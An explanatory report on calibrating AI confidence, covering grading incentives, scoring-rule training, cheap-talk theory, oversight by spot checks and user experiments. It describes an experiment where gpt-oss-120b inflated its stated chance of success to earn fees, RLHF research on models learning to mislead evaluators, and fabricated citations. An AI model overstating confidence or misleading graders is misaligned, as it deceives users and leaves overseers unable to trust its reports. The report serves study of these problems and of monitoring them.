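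A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models did not always improve on older ones. More reasoning and larger models generally helped. Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, so current systems can be well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions.

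### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models so often give a confident wrong answer instead of admitting doubt. The explanation covers both stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, including some facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has not learned the date cannot reliably tell a true claim about it from a false one. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model produces invalid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying statements as valid or invalid. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

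A model can have low confidence in an answer it gets wrong. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, and a model that hasn't learned a date should spread its probability over many dates. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward the outputs they want.

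Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and HLE, give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to score well on these benchmarks will therefore tend to produce a model that guesses.

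OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Although o4-mini got slightly more questions right, a non-expert who received an answer from it had a 24% chance of getting a correct one, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

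Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and a target of 0.9 means nine. A target of 0.75 means three (the paper prints two, which is a slip). The penalty of five points in the 200-question example corresponds to a target of five in six.

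Some current tests penalise errors, but lightly. AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and allows no web search, subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. That is about the same as the score for Mythos 5, because Mythos 5.1 abstains less often and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A user who cannot check the answers might well prefer the older model because it gives fewer wrong ones.

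According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the earlier Fable 5 ranked first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but only 15th on a component that measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. A model can do well on the index despite such errors because the index deducts only one point for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile even at 51% confidence. A patient deciding whether to take a drug would need much higher confidence than that.

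The theory explains the direction of the incentive better than its size. Developers optimise for many things besides benchmark rankings, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly in the question-answering audit even though their developers compete on similar tests. The theory is also mainly about abstaining. A model could guess and still accurately report 30% confidence, and under right-or-wrong grading the reported confidence would not affect its score.

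### Training a model to state its confidence truthfully

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the number counts. They used a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which the best strategy is to state the true one. The Brier score is an example. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

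The first term adds reward for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. The table shows the reward for three levels of stated confidence when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

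The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors choosing the best answer. Under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the average is p for every value of q, so stating confidence truthfully does not increase it.

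Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some proper scoring rules reward this strategy even with the first term. One is the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty for confident errors. Under that rule, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, would average about −0.07, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for the Brier score and other suitably bounded rules.

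Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, but some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed, so the model often lacked information it needed. Accuracy was nearly the same as under the ordinary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%), while calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mostly from the reward. Other researchers built on this reward in *RL-ARC* (2026).

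### Whether calibration carries over

This training requires questions with known answers, because c has to be 0 or 1. But an overseer most needs calibrated confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows. The training is useful for oversight only if a model that learns calibration on checkable questions stays calibrated on the others.

Damani and colleagues tested how the models trained on the multi-paragraph questions handled unfamiliar ones. They used six other question sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and GPQA. The table shows calibration error and AUC, with the six sets averaged together.

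| Training | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUC, familiar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Scoring-rule reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Scoring-rule training reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar questions to less than half of that under the ordinary reward, but the error was still seven times as large as on familiar questions. A developer who tested the model only on familiar questions would have reported near-perfect calibration, while a user asking unfamiliar ones would have faced a typical gap of about 21 points between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination carried over much better, with the AUC falling only from 0.69 to 0.68. When Damani and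 colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.25 on other subjects, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

All six unfamiliar sets have answer keys, and the model is tiny by current standards. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing uncheckable questions. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each and then spent almost three weeks on them. Nobody knew the answers in advance, but the researchers could check any solution afterwards with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

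Excluding problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's average forecast of success was 62%, but it solved nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. However, its AUC was 0.71, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine solutions, while the other 70 included five. The percentages would have badly misled a mathematician who took them literally, but using them to decide what to try first would have saved time.

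The experiment did not test scoring-rule training. Unlike in ordinary question answering, the model was forecasting whether it would find a proof, which is harder than judging an answer it has already written. It also picked the problems itself, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated. The AUC could easily have been quite different, because there were only nine solutions and several of them came from applying the same argument to linked problems.

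Even so, the result resembles that of Damani and colleagues, in that the ranking of the confidences held up better than their values. A rule such as "accept everything above 90%" depends on calibration, which seems to transfer poorly to new settings, whereas sending the least confident tenth of answers to an expert requires only discrimination. With either rule, an overseer still doesn't know how many errors remain among the answers that nobody checks.

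Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because a computer can easily verify a proof that was very hard to find. Research judgments often have no such check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. The conclusion came from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult biology tasks. It is an overall impression rather than a score, but it concerns a type of question that has no answer key to train on.

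A non-expert can partly test a model's confidence without knowing the right answer. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should not add up to more than 100%. A model that gives 70% to one date and, when asked again, 60% to another must be overconfident about at least one of them. Damani and colleagues found that after scoring-rule training, the totals stayed close to 100% on familiar questions but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar ones. Passing this test does not show that a model's confidence is reliable, since a model that gives the same false date at 95% every time would pass.

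Extending the training itself to harder questions is also difficult. Developers could ask people to grade answers to questions that have no answer key, but the model's confidence would then be scored against whether the grader accepted the answer, and the model would get the most reward by stating the probability of acceptance. Suppose graders accept a certain kind of false answer 80% of the time. The model would get the most reward by stating 80% confidence in those answers, even though they are all false.

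## Theory of an AI that gains from sounding confident

When graders reward an AI for every answer they accept, the AI gains from sounding more confident than its accuracy justifies. Economists have studied human advisers with similar motives since the 1980s. A listener who knows about such a motive can only partly correct for it, because exaggeration also destroys information.

### Why costless messages lose information

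An AI's stated confidence is usually what economists call cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver whose response to the message affects them both. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. When their interests differ, the sender's equilibrium message reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer their interests are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

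Suppose an AI knows the probability that its answer is right, and every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. The user chooses how heavily to rely on the answer, and does best when reliance equals that probability. The AI does best when reliance is five points higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual reliance and the level that is best for that side. If the user took percentages at face value, an AI with a 60% chance of being right would do best to report 65%. Once the user learned to subtract five points, the AI would do best to report 70%. Each further correction by the user would give the AI a reason to inflate its report again, so the user could not rely on exact percentages.

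Ranges can stay informative because claiming a higher one would make the user rely on the AI more than the AI wants. With a five-point bias, the AI can credibly report one of three ranges: below 13%, 13% to 47%, or above 47%. If the true figure is 40%, the reliance that suits the AI best is 45%. Reporting the middle range leads to 30% reliance and claiming the top range leads to 73%, so the AI does better to report the middle range. But the top range is so wide that the user can't tell a 60% answer from a 95% one.

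Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule behind these numbers in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer ranges.

| Bias towards reliance | Most ranges the AI can credibly report | Where they divide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 13% and 47% |
| 10 points | 2 | 30% |
| 25 points or more | 1 | Nowhere, so the message says nothing |

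The conflict is more extreme if the AI gains whenever the user accepts an answer, even a doubtful one. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always prefers the same one of two actions, no message carries information in equilibrium. If some phrase made users accept answers, the AI would gain by adding it to every answer, and users would stop being persuaded by it.

Comparisons can still be credible. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI that gains equally whichever of two answers a user accepts could truthfully report which is more likely to be right, though not how likely. But even a slight preference for one of the sales could decide what the seller says.

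### The Confidence Game

These models cover a single message, but people use the same chatbot repeatedly, and human advisers can lose credibility when a listener catches them out. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a two-round game in which an AI can gain now by exaggerating but may lose the user's trust. With the numbers from their experiment, each round goes as follows:

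1. The AI privately learns its chance of success at a task, which is 85% if the task is easy and 15% if it is hard.
2. The AI reports one of those two figures to the user.
3. The user either delegates the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it themselves, which costs 0.50 in effort and always succeeds. A completed task is worth 1.
4. A user who delegates sees whether the AI succeeded. A user who does the task themselves learns nothing about how the AI would have done.

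The AI earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. An honest AI always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. For an able AI, 80% of tasks are easy, compared with 20% for a less able one. The user doesn't know whether an AI is honest or able and has to infer both from its reports and any outcomes they see.

A user who does the task alone ends up with 0.50. Delegating it to an AI that succeeds with probability p leaves them with p − 0.10 on average, which is better only if p is above 60%. A user who knew p would therefore delegate every easy task and no hard ones.

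In the last round, a strategic AI has no future fees to protect, so it always claims an 85% chance of success. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is honest. Out of 100 tasks, the user expects 50 reports of 85% on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones. A report of 85% then means a 62% chance of success, which is just enough for the user to delegate. If the user thought the chance of honesty was 30%, the same report would mean a 56% chance of success, so they would ignore it and even an honest AI would get no work.

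Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first round, even though the AI has a reputation to protect. If the user expected every AI to be honest, they would take a high report as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic AI with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

If the AI's reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, its best strategy is to exaggerate on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, the AI has to weigh this round's fee against the next one. It fails at 85% of hard tasks, so always exaggerating is best only if this round's fee is worth more to it than 0.85 times the next. Otherwise it exaggerates on only some hard tasks. It doesn't stop completely, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck.

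An AI gains from understating its confidence only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest AIs give the user a reason not to do this, because they report high confidence only on easy tasks. The user must therefore think that honest AIs are a minority. In such an equilibrium, a strategic AI reports low confidence on every easy task but high confidence on some of the hard ones. The user tends to decline tasks with high reports, so they never see the likely failures.

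Unlike a non-expert, the user in this game can do the task themselves and recognise a failure. A patient who never learns that a chatbot's answer was wrong will not trust it less for the mistake, so the chatbot risks less by exaggerating.

### A language model in the AI's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model well behind today's best, play the AI. They told the model that it was strategic and capable, gave it its true chance of success, and asked it to maximise its fees. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, and collected about 4,000 reports. The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where it had been told the chance was 15%. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting 85% on 98% of the easy tasks.

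The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, it did so on 72% of them. Some of the difference is explained by the model underestimating how often the user would delegate. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately might therefore exaggerate more. The rate also depended on the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across the five versions for which the paper reports it.

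Exaggeration destroys information that users need to decide what to delegate. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy and the AI reports its confidence as gpt-oss-120b did. It claims an 85% chance of success on 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones, but succeeds at just under 60% of those 77. A user who knows this has no reason to delegate any of them. They do no worse than without the AI, but they lose the benefit of delegating the easy tasks because they can't tell which those are.

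Arghal and colleagues simulated a user to calculate the loss across all the combinations they had tested. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what they would have gained from an honest AI. Of that loss, 71% came from lost information, which even a user who knew how the AI reported could not recover. Teaching users to be sceptical would address only the other 29%.

In another test, the model answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. When the researchers asked only for an answer and a confidence level, it stated 82% confidence on average and got 73% right. Inside the game, it stated 86% and got 67% right, so its overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a weaker sign of which answers were right, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14. Arghal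 and colleagues could not explain why accuracy fell, so the incentive may not account for all of the extra overconfidence.

These results depend heavily on paying the AI when it is used. The prompt described the fee and told the model to pursue it, so the experiment does not show that ordinary chatbots exaggerate for this reason. But a company could put similar instructions in a prompt that users never see. Training might also create the motive without instructions, since companies benefit when people keep using their chatbots, but the experiment did not test this.

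Paying the AI only for successful tasks would not solve the problem, because a 15% chance of a fee is better than no chance. The AI would still gain whenever the user delegated a hard task. To have a reason to report honestly, it must lose something when it fails.

### A supervisor who cannot check the answers

A supervisor who wants honest answers may still reward false ones if checking them takes too many resources. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) presents two theorems about this problem.

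One theorem concerns a hypothetical question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model given only the question has to behave the same way in both cases. It cannot give the right answer more than half the time in the first case and abstain more than half the time in the second, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

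This argument is valid, but it applies only to models that must either answer or abstain. A model could instead give a 30% chance that the study exists, and it would be calibrated if 30% of such studies existed. The theorem therefore does not rule out honest uncertainty signals. It also assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists, although a model might well have learned different things if the study existed.

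The other theorem is about training, and it matters more for graded confidence. Suppose the supervisor lacks the resources to check a plausible answer. The supervisor then sees the same text whether the answer is true or fabricated, and so gives the same reward. Because training changes the model in the same way in both cases, these rewards cannot teach it to answer in one and abstain in the other. Confidence stated as a percentage has the same problem, because nobody can calculate a Brier score without knowing whether the answer was right. Adding a second judge does not help if that judge sees only what the supervisor passes on.

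Mason and Anand used Lean to verify that the training changes are identical when the supervisor sees the same thing. They argue only informally that the model therefore cannot become honest. Neither the theorem nor this argument covers what the model might learn from other questions. In Damani and colleagues' work, training on checkable questions partly carried over to unfamiliar ones.

### Stated confidence and token entropy

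Mason and Anand also tested small open models from four families: OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The AUC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance, because the models tended to be more confident when they were fabricating. Someone who knew this could reverse the signal and get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, but an ordinary user would not know to. Stated confidence was a very good signal for Claude Sonnet 5 in the trivia test, so the result does not describe newer models like it. The models Mason and Anand tested were much weaker, and some of the questions invited fabrication by asking about invented syndromes or conference talks that never took place.

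Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was a better signal in these models. On 200 questions, half of which had no valid answer, the researchers found that entropy separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.757. This figure is not directly comparable with an AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

They also estimated how accurate the models' responses would be if a supervisor checked some of them and replaced any fabrication with an abstention. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. The "random" row below is a calculation that assumes every check fixes any error it finds.

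| How the supervisor chooses what to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length of answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a separate look-up for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Checking 30% of responses, chosen by entropy, catches about 60% of the errors, twice as many as checking a random 30%. Choosing them by word count, which requires no access to the model's probabilities, catches about half of the errors.

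Entropy performs badly on citations because the models invented references more fluently than they recalled real ones. It also misses other confident fabrications. The paper is unclear about whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy than known facts, since one figure shows them with high entropy but the caption of another gives them lower entropy than known facts.

Mason and Anand argue that under standard training a model cannot change its entropy without affecting how often it is right. They leave open whether training against the entropy signal could defeat it. Their argument looks too strong even for standard training. A model calculates its probabilities from internal scores, and multiplying them all by five would turn a 60–40 split between two tokens into 88–12. Entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.52, but the model's first choice would stay the same.

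A uniform change like that might leave the ranking of answers mostly unchanged. Rewarding fabrications could do more damage. If a supervisor keeps approving false answers of a certain kind, reinforcement learning will make their tokens more probable, and their entropy will tend to fall. Entropy could therefore become a worse signal of error even if nobody intended it.

### Training on human approval

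*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on human ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its wrong answers more convincing. Two small models, now long obsolete, answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

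Approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed. In one version of the passage task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The evaluators could read the passages and test the programs, so they lacked time more than knowledge.

Later work casts doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce models that exploit the reward. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Support for that claim therefore has to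 come from other evidence.

### Making honest reporting pay

Random spot checks can make exaggeration unprofitable. Suppose an AI gains g each time a user relies on an answer, and loses L each time a check shows that an answer it gave with high confidence was wrong. If a supervisor checks a share s of answers, claiming high confidence in an answer with probability p of being right earns an average of

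g − s(1 − p)L

If an AI gains nothing from reporting low confidence, it benefits from reporting high confidence only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is greater than 1 − g/(sL). Here g is the gain from sounding confident, s is the share of answers checked, and L is the penalty for a confident answer found to be wrong. Setting this threshold at 60%, as in the Confidence Game, requires sL to be 2.5 times g. A supervisor who checks 10% of answers would therefore need a penalty of 25 times the gain, and one who checks 1% would need 250 times. But if the penalty is too harsh, the AI does best to hedge on many answers that the user ought to accept. For example, with a penalty of 100 times the gain and 10% of answers checked, the AI would benefit from reporting high confidence only when p is above 90%.

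Spot checks can get around Mason and Anand's theorem about training, because the supervisor checks a few answers thoroughly instead of looking briefly at every answer. The AI must not be able to predict which answers the supervisor will check. The method fails if nobody can establish the right answer, no matter how much effort they put in.

The checks have to include confident answers. If people check only the doubtful ones, as in confidence-based routing, an AI can avoid scrutiny by always sounding sure. Sah and colleagues' participants gave advisers this opportunity by buying feedback less often for confident ones. Checks should also cover answers the user rejected, since in the Confidence Game a rejection hides the outcome.

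A modest number of checks can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose a supervisor checks 50 random answers that an AI gave at 95% confidence, and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. If the AI is actually right 80% of the time, the chance of an alarm is about 95%. If it is right 95% of the time, as it claims, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. Feedback may also make users more careful. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues with 180 participants, in which giving users feedback on each item and a score for their own decisions roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

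Penalising an AI for false confidence stops its confidence claims from being cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, with models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. A penalty for lying falls between the two. The size of the penalty matters, because a proper scoring rule may not keep an AI honest if the AI also gains from being used. Under the Brier score, overstating 50% as 60% adds only 0.01 to the average penalty. If the overstatement is enough to make the user rely on the answer, and the AI gains more than 0.01 from being used, the AI does better by exaggerating.

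Supervisors can also use signals that the model does not write, such as token entropy or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Probes do not always work on new cases. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), but it did no better than chance on their models' misleading answers. The bugs in their training make that failure harder to interpret.

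Access is another obstacle. Mason and Anand note that outsiders typically get only text from leading models, although exporting entropy added only about 2.4% overhead to running their models. Only the developer can then check the signal, and the developer may also benefit when users trust the answers. A developer who publishes the signal needs to keep it out of the training reward, or the model may learn to produce low entropy whether or not its answers are right.

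## Experiments on whether people believe AI uncertainty signals

An honest signal that tracks errors is still useless if people ignore or misunderstand it. Researchers test for this by showing people an AI's answer and asking how likely it is to be right. Most of these experiments don't measure what people would do with the answer.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

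Most participants could not have answered the exam questions alone. When Steyvers and colleagues asked them for their own answers, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They were about as accurate as the model, scoring 51% where GPT-3.5 scored 52%, and 45% where PaLM 2 scored 47%.

The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For exam questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, and for trivia it was a P(True) score. They compared how well this confidence and the participants' estimates matched the model's actual accuracy. The calibration gap is the calibration error of the participants' estimates minus that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUC of the model's confidence minus that of the participants' estimates.

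| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o (trivia), calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (trivia), AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

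With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. For trivia, it was only 0.024. The discrimination gap was large in all three cases (0.162, 0.144 and 0.188), and participants' AUCs were about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models had about their own errors.

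The researchers found no evidence that participants who thought they knew a subject were better at this. For GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest.

### Adding doubt to the wording

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and also varied the explanations' length. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it was their velocity. Some participants saw this answer with a long explanation, others with a short one, and others with only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

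The wording strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure" for all three models. Participants also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence. A newer paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), similarly found that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

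These AUCs are close to chance partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the model was confident. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Matched wording closed about a third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model (last column of the table). For trivia, people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, which was somewhat too low.

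These figures are simulated, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, so the improvement was a little over half of that shown in the table. People might respond more strongly to a chatbot whose hedges had proved reliable, or stop noticing hedges they saw every day.

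Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce mistakes. In its long "not sure" explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible because they are stuck together. The prompt required the model to explain why it was not sure, so it produced a reason. A reader who knew no physics might remember the false reason as well as the doubt. A plain statement of confidence avoids this problem.

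### Which results depend on old models

All three models are obsolete. Their accuracy, the quality of their internal confidence, and the lack of doubt in their default explanations may therefore not match those of newer models, but the findings about how people respond to wording and length do not depend much on which model wrote the text. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, said in its announcement that chatbots did not automatically express their confidence, and developers could change this at any time.

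The calibration gap depends on both the people and the model. Suppose someone gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. If the model is right 52% of the time, their calibration error is 0.28. If a better model is right 85% of the time, the error falls to 0.05, although the person's ratings haven't changed. Their AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because they rate right and wrong answers the same. The calibration gap may therefore be much smaller for today's models on the same exam questions, but that would not mean people had become better at spotting errors.

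The discrimination gap could also narrow if a newer model's explanations revealed more of its doubt, or widen if they made its errors sound more plausible. The model's internal confidence might not be any better. In *ConfidenceBench*, several recent models were reasonably accurate but stated their confidence so badly that they scored worse than a calibrated random guesser.

### How people read "possible" and "likely"

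Participants in the wording experiment agreed on the order of "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", but a user also has to judge how much doubt a phrase implies. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. One reader may therefore take "it is possible that this drug is safe" as a warning while another finds it reassuring.

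The same phrase can also mean different things to the same person. People read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one. When researchers held the frequency constant, people read the phrase as a higher probability for events with severe consequences. If this carries over to chatbots, a "possible" stroke would sound more likely than a "possible" headache, even if both were equally common.

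Standard scales may help with part of this problem. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough that doctors and intelligence analysts use them in standardised scales. A chatbot limited to those five phrases would be easier to interpret than one that alternated between "presumably", "I believe" and "in all likelihood". Interpretations of "possible" vary widely, however, so printing a number beside each phrase would probably still help.

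Even when readers agree on what uncertainty words mean, the words help only if the model uses them in the same way. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. "Toss-up" averaged 50% and "definite" 99%. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express uncertainty in such words, then converted the words to numbers using the human averages. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the AUC was below 0.5, so a reader who gave the words their usual meaning would have tended to trust its wrong answers more than its right ones.

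Duan and colleagues then estimated how uncertain a given model was when it used each word, by fitting the numbers to how often the model's answers were right. Models often used "possible", for example, to express much less uncertainty than people take it to mean. Developers could use these estimates to translate a model's hedges into words or numbers that people would understand correctly. But they would need questions with known answers to make the estimates, and might have to redo them for each new model.

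### How people read a percentage

Numerical confidence levels avoid the vagueness of words like "possible", but people do not necessarily take them at face value. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence level, and then judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could not check the claim and had only the confidence level to go on. After each of the 50 rounds, they learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

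The researchers used the participants' choices to infer how they had read the numbers. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that a person thinks it is right, their model is

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. Someone who took every confidence number at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. At the start, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. The table shows what these averages imply.

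| AI's stated confidence | Chance a typical participant thought the AI was right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% |

People took high confidence almost literally but trusted the AI too much when its confidence was low. This makes errors harder to catch, because low confidence is meant to make people suspicious. A patient who reads 30% as even odds, for example, misses the warning that the answer is probably wrong. People also differed widely from these averages, especially in w, and the results may not apply to medical advice because the AI's claims were about dots.

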